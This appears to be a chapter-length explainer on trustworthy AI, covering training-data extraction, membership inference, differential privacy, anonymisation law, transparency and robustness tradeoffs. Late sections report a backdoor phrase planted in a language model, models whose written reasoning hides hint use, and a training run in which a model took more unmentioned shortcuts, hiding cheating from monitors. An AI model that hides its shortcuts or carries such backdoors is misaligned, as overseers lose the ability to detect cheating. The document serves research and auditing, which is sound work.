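A language model has memorised a passage if training has led it to give that passage a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage. To test whether training data stays secret, researchers commonly take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists conditions that raise the risk, including rare or repeated passages, larger models and longer prompts.

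A model's output can match a passage in its training data even if the model hasn't memorised it. For example, any competent model can continue a list of the months. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports a comparison in which capable models reproduced training text and similar text from outside the training data at essentially the same rate, because they were copying from the prompt. A fair test therefore counts a passage as extracted only if the model gives it a clearly higher probability than similar text that was not in its training data.

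Safeguards on commercial services don't always prevent the extraction of training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested whether particular books could be recovered from four commercial models. It recovered *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Most of the experiments made only one attempt per book, so the results are a loose lower bound on what can be extracted, and the paper doesn't conclude that Claude memorises more than the other three models. Novels aren't personal data, but a model that can reproduce a whole book might also reproduce private text, such as a letter, from its training data.

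Further training can make it easier to extract personal data that a model has already memorized. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports this effect in three models with 8 to 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Training them further on harmless facts that included no personal data made it easier to extract real email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from an American energy company. The models never produced decoy addresses that had been kept out of training, so they were recalling addresses rather than inventing them. Their reasoning and refusals hardly changed, so ordinary release tests would have missed the problem. The evidence covers only email addresses from one collection, but it is a good reason to repeat extraction tests after an update.

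### Was this record used in training?

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in the training data. It works because a model usually predicts a text better after training on it. Since some texts are easy to predict anyway, the strongest attacks also train "reference models", some with the text and some without, and check which group the target model resembles.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well an attack could tell whether a text was in a language model's training data. The models they attacked had 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured how often the attack scored a training text higher than an unseen one, where guessing gives 50%. After ordinary training with one pass through the data, the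 attack's highest success rate on any model was 70%, and its rate on the largest model was 55%. Repeating the training data increased the risk. For one small model, the rate rose from 62% to 74% when it trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

Earlier studies had reported about 80%, but they often compared training texts with texts published later. This distribution shift meant the attack could succeed by detecting a text's date. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between success at membership inference and extraction, so a provider that runs only one of the two tests may miss leaks the other would find.

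Averages over all texts can hide a serious leak. An attack that is certain about 50 patients and guesses about everyone else has an average accuracy close to 50%. Researchers therefore also report the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) covers models with extra training on a smaller collection of texts. In one set of its results, an attack ranked 72% of pairs correctly but detected only 5.3% of the training texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 1 in 100 candidate texts were in the training data, about 19 in 20 of the attack's alarms would be false. The attack would work poorly for someone checking a long list of names, but it would still expose the people it identified correctly.

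### Differential privacy

Attack tests can reveal a leak but can't prove that there is none. Removing names isn't enough either. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the European standards body ETSI could single out people in an American census dataset from their age, race, sex and country. Totals can also reveal information about individuals. In an example from the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report states that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

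Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from any combination of outputs. A computation M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The numbers ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) set the strength of the differential privacy guarantee, and smaller values make it stronger. If both are 0, every possible output has the same probability with or without a given person's data, so nobody can learn anything about that person from the output. But because this is true for every person, the output cannot depend on the data at all, which makes it useless.

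To see what epsilon means, let S be all the outputs that would make an attacker say "her record was in the data". The probability on the left is then the attacker's detection rate and the one on the right is the false-alarm rate, so with δ near zero

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate

| ε | e^ε | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest detection rate at 1 false alarm in 100,000 |
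|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.0011% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.0027% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.0074% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 0.055% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no limit | 3.0% |

At epsilon 8 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which rules out nothing. Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit of 99.97%. The factor e^ε also limits how far an output can shift someone's beliefs. An insurer who starts out 50% sure that a woman's record was in the data could become at most 73% sure at epsilon 1, but up to 99.97% sure at epsilon 8.

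The formula can also expose a false privacy claim, because an attack's results set a lower limit on epsilon. Ignoring sampling error, the attack with a 5.3% detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate shows that the model couldn't have had a guarantee with epsilon below ln 5.3, or about 1.7.

Delta (δ) allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and it should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. For example, a program that published each record in full with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, but it would publish about ten records from a dataset of ten million.

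### Training with noise

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google trained a language model with 1 billion parameters under differential privacy from the start. Private training of this kind repeats a few steps:

1. Draw a random batch of examples from the training data.
2. For each example, calculate the gradient, a list of the changes to the model's parameters that would reduce its error on that example fastest.
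3. Clip the gradient. If its overall size is above a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit. A very unusual record might have a gradient 12 times too large, and the program would divide it by 12.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every number in the total, and divide by the size of the batch.
5. Adjust the model by this noisy average, add the step to the privacy account, and draw a new batch.

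Each example's gradient has to be clipped before noise is added, because noise can hide an example's influence only if that influence has a known maximum. Large batches help because the sum of the clipped gradients needs the same amount of noise whether it comes from 100 examples or 500,000, so the average over a larger batch contains less noise. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 examples, and the standard deviation of the noise was 0.61 times the clipping limit.

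Accounting is necessary because each training step reveals a little more about the data. In the simplest method, the epsilons add up, so a total of 2 over VaultGemma's 100,000 steps would leave 0.00002 for each. Google could use much less noise than that would require because an attacker doesn't know which batches contained a given example, and each example had only a small chance of being in any one batch. Privacy losses at different steps also partly cancel out. Accounting software tracks the whole distribution of possible losses and converts it into a single epsilon at the end.

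### What VaultGemma guarantees, and its cost

Google guarantees ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is several hundred words. At a 1% false-alarm rate, nobody can detect that a particular sequence was in the training data more than 7.4% of the time. The δ offers less protection than its small size suggests, because 13 trillion tokens of training data make about 13 billion sequences. A program that published each sequence with probability δ would be expected to publish one or two. The definition alone allows such a program, although noisy training doesn't fail this abruptly.

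The guarantee applies to each training sequence rather than to each person. Google's training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Epsilon grows in proportion to the number of copies, so a sequence that occurs twice has an epsilon of up to 4, and one that occurs seven times has an epsilon of up to 14, at which point the limit is meaningless. The limit is equally weak for a person whose address appears on seven different websites.

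Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and found no memorised continuations, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had some. But VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size with ordinary training. The last two rows of the table come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured the average share of correct facts in texts the models generated.

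| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible ending | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct facts, texts on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct facts, texts on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google itself compares VaultGemma with ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably comes from VaultGemma's older design and training recipe rather than from privacy. The large loss on trivia makes sense, since an obscure fact may appear in only a few documents, and private training limits the influence of each. Binkyte and colleagues add that the loss of accuracy can be disproportionately large for sensitive groups.

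Developers can reduce computation by taking an ordinary model and using private training only for the last stage, such as training on a hospital's own letters. This protects the letters but not the web pages the model learned from earlier, so calling the result a "private model" would be misleading.

### Checking a claim of differential privacy

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, March 2025) is meant for people who have to judge claims of differential privacy. It arranges the relevant factors in a pyramid and describes common pitfalls, which it calls privacy hazards. Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a vendor's guide, lists the pyramid's layers as epsilon and delta, the unit of privacy, algorithm design, utility, bias, the trust model, security and data collection. Each layer depends on those below it, so a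 small epsilon at the top gives little protection if the lower layers are weak.

VaultGemma shows why a buyer has to consider more than epsilon and the privacy unit. Under its trust model, Google adds the noise during training, so people still have to trust Google with the original text. A thief who copied the training data would get that text without any noise. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether Google collected the text lawfully.

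For the hospital risk model, the natural unit to protect is a patient with all of her admissions. If the developer protected each admission separately at epsilon 1, a patient with ten admissions would have an epsilon of up to 10, and the people admitted most often, who tend to be the sickest, would have the weakest protection. A testable requirement would set limits on epsilon and delta for each patient, and developers would have to provide both the privacy accounting and the results of attacks on the finished model.

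### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to claim that their models contain no personal data. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB concluded that not every model trained on personal data is anonymous. For example, a model built to imitate a particular person's voice can't qualify. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk, for every person in those data, that someone will extract personal data directly from the model or that a query will produce such data, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

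The EDPB tells authorities to check whether developers used effective techniques such as differential privacy, but it doesn't set a maximum epsilon. It warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Authorities may ask for less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anyone can download.

Making a model anonymous can limit the legal consequences of training it unlawfully. If a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't cover the model's later operation, and that the unlawful training shouldn't affect that operation. The training itself was still a breach.

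The position has changed since then. On 4 September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB*. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, names the case as an influence on the new guidelines. The EDPB adopted these as a draft in July 2026, and the public consultation runs until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. For example, excerpts from patient records may be personal data for the hospital that can identify the patients, but not for an independent research institute that can't.

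Under the draft's three criteria, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about the same person, or infer something specific and meaningful about that person. If data fail one of these criteria, further analysis is needed to decide whether they are anonymous. The inference criterion is the most relevant to AI models, because a user can prompt a model with known facts about someone to obtain new ones.

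To test whether an inference depends on someone's data, the EDPB suggests making a second version without that person's record and checking whether the inference still works. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison but covers every possible output, while the EDPB applies it to one inference at a time. Both allow general lessons to be drawn from the data. For example, a bank may learn from old loan records that people in certain circumstances rarely repay. It can apply this to a new customer without revealing anything about the people in the records, though the new customer may still feel that the bank knows too much.

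Developers can't rely on terms of use that forbid extraction, since the EDPB doesn't treat a ban in a contract as equivalent to a ban in law. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification easier, and recommends reassessing anonymous data from time to time.

### Does a large epsilon protect anyone?

Adding less noise produces better models, so developers are tempted to accept an epsilon of 8 or more. One defence of this choice is that the formula describes the worst case, so it holds even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. The usual proofs for private training also assume that the attacker sees the model after every step, whereas a real attacker usually has only the finished model. An epsilon of 8 still restricts attackers who must avoid false alarms. If they allow at most one false alarm in 100,000, they can detect no more than 3% of the records, which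 makes it hard to pick out a few dozen patients from a whole city. Clipping also reduces the influence of unusual records, no matter how little noise is added afterwards.

If attacks fail on a model trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8, the failure may have little to do with epsilon, because attacks also did poorly on the models that Hayes and colleagues tested, which had no differential privacy. To show that the noise added by differential privacy protected the data, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with noise and one without, and attack both. The test should concentrate on the most exposed records, for example by adding invented patients with very unusual histories to the training data, since a method that protects the average patient may fail to protect one with a rare disease.

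The size of epsilon also means little without the unit it applies to. An epsilon of 8 per person, however much text she wrote, is a stronger guarantee than VaultGemma's 2 per sequence if she wrote more than four sequences. For a single record, though, an epsilon of 8 is too weak to prove secrecy. It may well protect most people against most attackers, but the developer has to show that by testing the model with attacks, as it would for a model without any guarantee.

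## Transparency

A developer may have run every known attack on a model, but the patients whose records it used can't know that unless somebody tells them. How much information makes a system transparent depends on who needs the information and why.

| Who | What they need to know | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Its limits and the conditions in which the provider tested it | Decide whether it suits their setting |
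| User, such as a nurse | That the output comes from an AI system, and how sure the system is | Decide how much weight to give it |
| Affected person, such as a patient or job applicant | That the system played a part in a decision, and on what grounds | Correct a wrong record or contest the decision |
| Auditor | The data and logs, with access to the model itself | Check the provider's claims |

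Different groups need different information about an AI system. A log of every score from the past year would help an auditor but not a nurse treating a patient. According to DIN's *Information technology* (2024), a project page for the draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 12792, the standard sorts information about AI systems into elements and describes how each one matters to different groups.

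### Disclosure, explanation and interpretability

Disclosure is information about a system as a whole, such as which hospitals supplied the training data. An explanation is information about a single output, such as why the model gave one patient a score of 0.62. Interpretability is how well people can understand the way a model's internal numbers produce its outputs.

A system can have one kind of transparency, such as disclosure, interpretability or explanations of individual outputs, without the others. A company can describe its training data in full and still not understand the network it trained on them. A formula with nine weighted measurements is easy to interpret, but a vendor may keep the weights secret. Publishing a language model's billions of parameters discloses a lot but doesn't explain any particular answer.

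### Instructions, cards and logs

Under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions for use. These include:

- the intended purpose, and the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the provider found in testing
- known circumstances that could reduce performance or create risks
- where appropriate, performance for specific groups and requirements for the input data
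- information that helps staff interpret the output, and measures for human oversight
- changes the provider planned in advance, maintenance needs, and how to collect and read the logs

The instructions for the hospital risk model might state that it caught 80% of deteriorating adults on general wards and that nobody has tested it on children.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A useful log for the hospital would contain the time, the patient's record, the score and the version of the model. Without the version number, nobody could tell whether an undisclosed update caused a change in scores. An investigator can use a log to reconstruct what happened, but not to find out why the model gave a particular score.

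Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Responsible AI UK's *Transparency Toolkit version 1.1* (2025) suggests that labels could also describe the system's limitations and whether a person has reviewed the output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not medical devices as such, so a patient on the ward probably couldn't ask for an explanation.

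Model cards developed independently of legislation. Researchers at Google proposed them in 2019 as short documents that state a model's intended uses, the data behind its test results, and its performance for different groups. The major AI companies now publish much longer versions, often called system cards, which also cover safeguards and dangerous capabilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with sections on training, biological and cyber risks, outside testing, cheating, and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. Because the cards have become hard to compare, Free Systems' *Model Cards* condenses them into a set of trading cards.

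The length of a document shows little about whether its readers can use it. A hospital could make usability a testable requirement by giving 60 nurses a model's instructions and asking whether they may use the model for a 12-year-old. If all 60 answer correctly, the 3/n rule puts the share of nurses who would answer wrongly below about 5%.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots and many other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies that build them on 100 indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports and received seven. They collected public information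 on another six companies themselves, with some help from an AI agent.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM had the highest score in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest, 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies publish nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps they take to reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that publish their models' weights can also score low, as DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) did.

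The 17-point fall since 2024 exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Low scores from four companies new to the index also pulled the average down by about eight points. But some of the decline is real. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and in 2025 AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used for training.

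The total score is a poor measure of how useful the information is to any particular reader, because disclosing an organisation chart counts for as much as disclosing the overlap between training and test data. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed that overlap, so outsiders can't tell how far a high benchmark score reflects memorised answers. The scores are also for older models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and all three companies have released several models since.

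### What makes an explanation good?

A common way to explain a score is to divide it among the inputs. Suppose the average patient scores 0.10 and one man scores 0.62. With his low blood pressure and an average age, the model would give 0.30. With his age and average blood pressure, it would give 0.20. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added:

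blood pressure = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.62 − 0.20)] = 0.31

age = ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.62 − 0.30)] = 0.21

The two values add up to 0.52, exactly the difference between his score and the average.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and stable if it changes little when the input or the conditions change slightly. An explanation that cites blood pressure for every patient is stable but often unfaithful. If such slight changes greatly alter what the model computes, a faithful explanation will be unstable.

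Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, measured the stability of explanations for a simple model that uses the wording of Telegram messages to predict which ones people will forward most. They compared the weights it gave to different pieces of text with a reference, where a distance of 0 means no difference. The distance was 0.13 with 4,000 training messages and 0.33 with 300. Even with 300 messages, the model's conformal coverage, the share of cases in which its set of possible answers contains the right one, was 91%, above the 90% target. Shakhovska and colleagues treat the larger distance as a failure of the explanation. But explanations for this type of model are exact, so they correctly reflected the different weights the model had learned from less data.

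Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. It can show that the man's low blood pressure raised his score, but not whether treating it would lower his risk. Mukundan and colleagues show that accurate predictions can't settle such questions when different causes would produce the same data. For example, 1,000 reported infections could come from 2,000 real infections with half detected, or from 10,000 with a tenth detected. Two models could predict the reports equally well but give different estimates of total infections, and more reports of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

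### Why good predictions don't guarantee good explanations

The main result of Shakhovska and colleagues, published in August 2026, is a theorem about what tests of predictions can reveal. The proof takes a reliable model and makes a compromised copy that also responds to one extra input, v:

log-odds from the copy = log-odds from the reliable model + W × v

The input v is 0 in every test case, so both models give the same outputs throughout the test. Their accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage are therefore identical, as is any other metric calculated from the test cases, the correct answers and the models' outputs. But the models' sensitivity to v differs by W, which can be arbitrarily large, and the copy starts to make errors when v becomes 1 in use.

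Suppose v marks records from a new brand of bedside monitor that no hospital in the test used, and W is 3. The copy then gives a patient whose true risk is 5% a score of 51%, which is high enough to call a doctor. A deliberate attack can work the same way, with a secret phrase in place of the monitor.

Shakhovska and colleagues built such a pair of models. Their predictions were identical in the test, but once v was active, the reliable model was right 82% of the time and the copy 41%. A second theorem shows that the two models remain hard to tell apart even if v varies slightly in the test data instead of staying constant. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a small language model to classify the Telegram messages and planted a rare phrase in some of the training data. Coverage on clean messages stayed at 88% to 90%, the same as for an unpoisoned model. Adding the phrase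 to messages changed the model's answer in the way an attacker would want in up to 99% of cases, compared with 39% without the poisoning.

The theorem is correct, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. As Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge, it proves that such a pair can exist, not that real models often contain a hidden input of this kind. It also applies only to testers who look at a sample of ordinary cases. Someone who can send the model records she chooses could set v to 1 and see the score jump, without access to the model's internals. This is easy if v is one field in a patient record, but if v is a secret phrase, she would have to guess it, and access to the internals might be the only practical way to find it.

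The theorem also uses "explanation" in an unusual sense, to mean the model's sensitivity to every input, measured against a trusted reference model. A hospital buying its first risk model wouldn't have such a reference. Ordinary explanations of single outputs would miss the fault, because v never differs from its usual value in the test and so its Shapley value is 0 for every test patient in both models. The result is a good argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals, but not for relying on the explanations that nurses and patients see.

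### Can people trust a model's written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like the ideal explanation, since anyone can read it. To test whether it is faithful, researchers usually:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
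3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions and six types of hint, including appeals to the user's opinion and information the model shouldn't have used. Faithfulness depended on the model's design and training and on the type of hint, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

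*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible, because an account can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly. A model may also mention the professor without being swayed by him. The paper's experiments used three models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how often this happens in larger ones. The distinction matters little for detecting cheating, because if a model uses a leaked answer and its reasoning leaves that out, a monitor will miss it, however accurate the rest of the reasoning is.

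Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning used related terms, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept discussing its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

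Reasoning may become unfaithful even if developers don't penalise it directly. In toy experiments described in *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising a model's final answer for admitting a form of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. UK AISI compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat. The model trained with a KL penalty, a common setting that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, gave reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the other model's reasoning did. This small follow-up study suggests that developers should test faithfulness again after changing their training method, even if the change has nothing to do with reasoning.

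Future models may also do less of their reasoning in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work partly outside the usual sequence of written steps. If so, its written reasoning could be accurate but omit part of how it reached an answer.

### Is transparency a requirement in its own right?

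On one view, transparency matters only because it lets people check the other requirements. If an independent auditor with full access confirmed that a recruitment model was accurate, robust and private, then on this view publishing more about the model would add nothing.

But an audit of the whole system doesn't show that any single decision was right. An applicant may have lost a job because her file lists the wrong degree, and she can't correct the file without knowing that it counted against her. Mukundan and colleagues argue that respecting a person's autonomy requires giving her an effective opportunity to challenge an institution's conclusions about her, without having to prove some unknowable "true" trait. Someone who sees transparency as a way of finding errors can answer that these challenges also find errors, one person at a time. That is largely right, and it explains why the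 applicant needs different information from the auditor.

The view that transparency matters only because it uncovers other faults is harder to apply to the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. If a chatbot gave advice as good as any human counsellor's and kept every conversation private, telling its users what it is wouldn't uncover a fault in its accuracy, robustness or privacy. Yet someone who had confided in it for a year, believing it was a person, would have good reason to feel deceived.

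Transparency is partly a means of checking AI systems and partly a requirement in its own right, which affects what a provider may offer instead of disclosure. A company that wants to keep its training data secret could let an independent auditor examine them, because the purpose of disclosing the data is to allow a check. But it can't make up for passing off a chatbot as a person by improving the chatbot's answers, because users should be told that they are talking to a machine however good its answers are.

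## Conflicts between the requirements

When a hospital needs a risk model to be accurate, robust, private and transparent, improving one of these properties often makes another worse. Some of these conflicts have been proved mathematically and apply to every method as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Others have been observed with particular training methods, or could be reduced with more data or computing power.

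### Robustness and accuracy

The usual defence against attacks is adversarial training, in which the model learns from examples that the training program has altered in the most damaging way it can find. Models trained this way often do worse on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some data this loss is unavoidable.

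In their construction, a model has to tell apart two equally common groups, y = +1 and y = −1. With numbers filled in, it has 10,001 measurements of each case:

- One strong measurement equals y 95% of the time and −y the other 5%.
- Each of 10,000 weak measurements comes from a bell curve with mean 0.03 × y and standard deviation 1.

The sign of a single weak measurement matches y 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 measurements has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time.

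An attacker who can change every measurement by up to 0.06 can shift each weak measurement by −0.06 × y. This moves the mean to −0.03 × y, and the sign of the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong measurement is always 1 or −1, so the attacker can't change its sign. A model that uses only the strong measurement is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No other model can escape the conflict. After the attack, a case with a correct strong measurement looks exactly like an ordinary case from the other group with a wrong one. The model has to treat them alike, so whenever it gets one right it gets the other wrong. These confusing cases make up 5% of ordinary cases but 95% of attacked ones. A model with 99% ordinary accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%, so under attack it is right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%. Trying to do better on the remaining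 attacked cases would cost far more ordinary accuracy than it gained. In general,

accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × error rate on ordinary cases

With 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76%. More data wouldn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how much the model has seen.

### Do real data have this structure?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that common image collections have a gap between categories. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two pictures from different categories differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical attack changes each value by at most 0.031. If the gap between categories is more than twice the largest allowed change, a model that assigns every picture to the nearest category is always right, even under attack, because no allowed change can bring a picture closer to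 another category. In the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, the bell curves overlap, so there is no gap.

This proves that a robust and accurate model exists, but not that anyone can train it. Building the nearest-category model requires every picture that could belong to each category, but developers have only a sample. Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on current training methods.

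Patients are harder to separate into groups than pictures of cats and lorries, since two people with nearly identical records can have different outcomes. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proved for a family of overlapping bell-shaped groups that adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data. But overlap doesn't always cause this loss, because Kumano's formulas imply that the same rule is best with and without an attack if all measurements are independent and equally noisy.

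In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a limit, for small attacks, on how far the most robust boundary between two groups can lie from the most accurate one. Their theorem covers models flexible enough to draw any boundary. The limit is proportional to the size of the attack if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and to the square root of that size if it has corners. Earlier impossibility results for models with straight boundaries were therefore partly due to the models' simplicity. The guarantee for finite data is much less practical, because with ten measurements per example and an attack of size 0.1, it needs on the order of 10¹⁵ examples or more.

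### The price of robustness in practice

Part of the loss comes from having too little data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that even correct extra examples can make a model worse. Suppose an outcome always equals measurement a, and measurement b is irrelevant. A model trained without examples involving either gives both a weight of 0, so its error is a. It is then trained on a correct example in which a, b and the outcome are all 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and a method that selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares sets both to 0.5. The error is now 0.5a − 0.5b. If a and b are unrelated and the variance of b is more than three times that of a, the average squared error increases.

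More training data can reduce the conflict between accuracy and robustness. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, and adding unlabelled images improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how far scale alone could improve robustness. Their best CIFAR-10 model classified 93.7% of ordinary pictures correctly and 73.7% under attack. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, roughly their estimate for people, because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. The human estimate is rough, since the only participants were three members of the research team. Reaching 90% with the methods of 2024 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on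 25,000 GPUs, so better methods are the only realistic way to get there.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unmodified images than ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model was 5.9 points less accurate on such images than the best ordinary model of any design. The gap has narrowed over the years.

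Newer image-and-text models have further reduced the conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training from the start on web-scale data. The resulting model classified 74.8% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly and 60.0% under attack, compared with 76.6% and 0% for OpenAI's CLIP. It was larger than CLIP and had more training data, so the 1.8-point difference probably understates how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a model robust. Adversarial training also often adds five to ten times the computation. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) uses less computation by adapting an existing model. Its method kept 64% to 67% ordinary accuracy, compared with 49% to 56% for earlier adaptations, and was about as robust as one of the best of them. For images, the conflict therefore seems to depend mostly on training methods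 and computation.

### Privacy and rare cases

Differentially private training limits each record's influence, which can reduce accuracy most for small groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained models to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500.

| Training | Accuracy on the digit 2 | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
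|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Private, ε = 6.2 | 98% | 77% |

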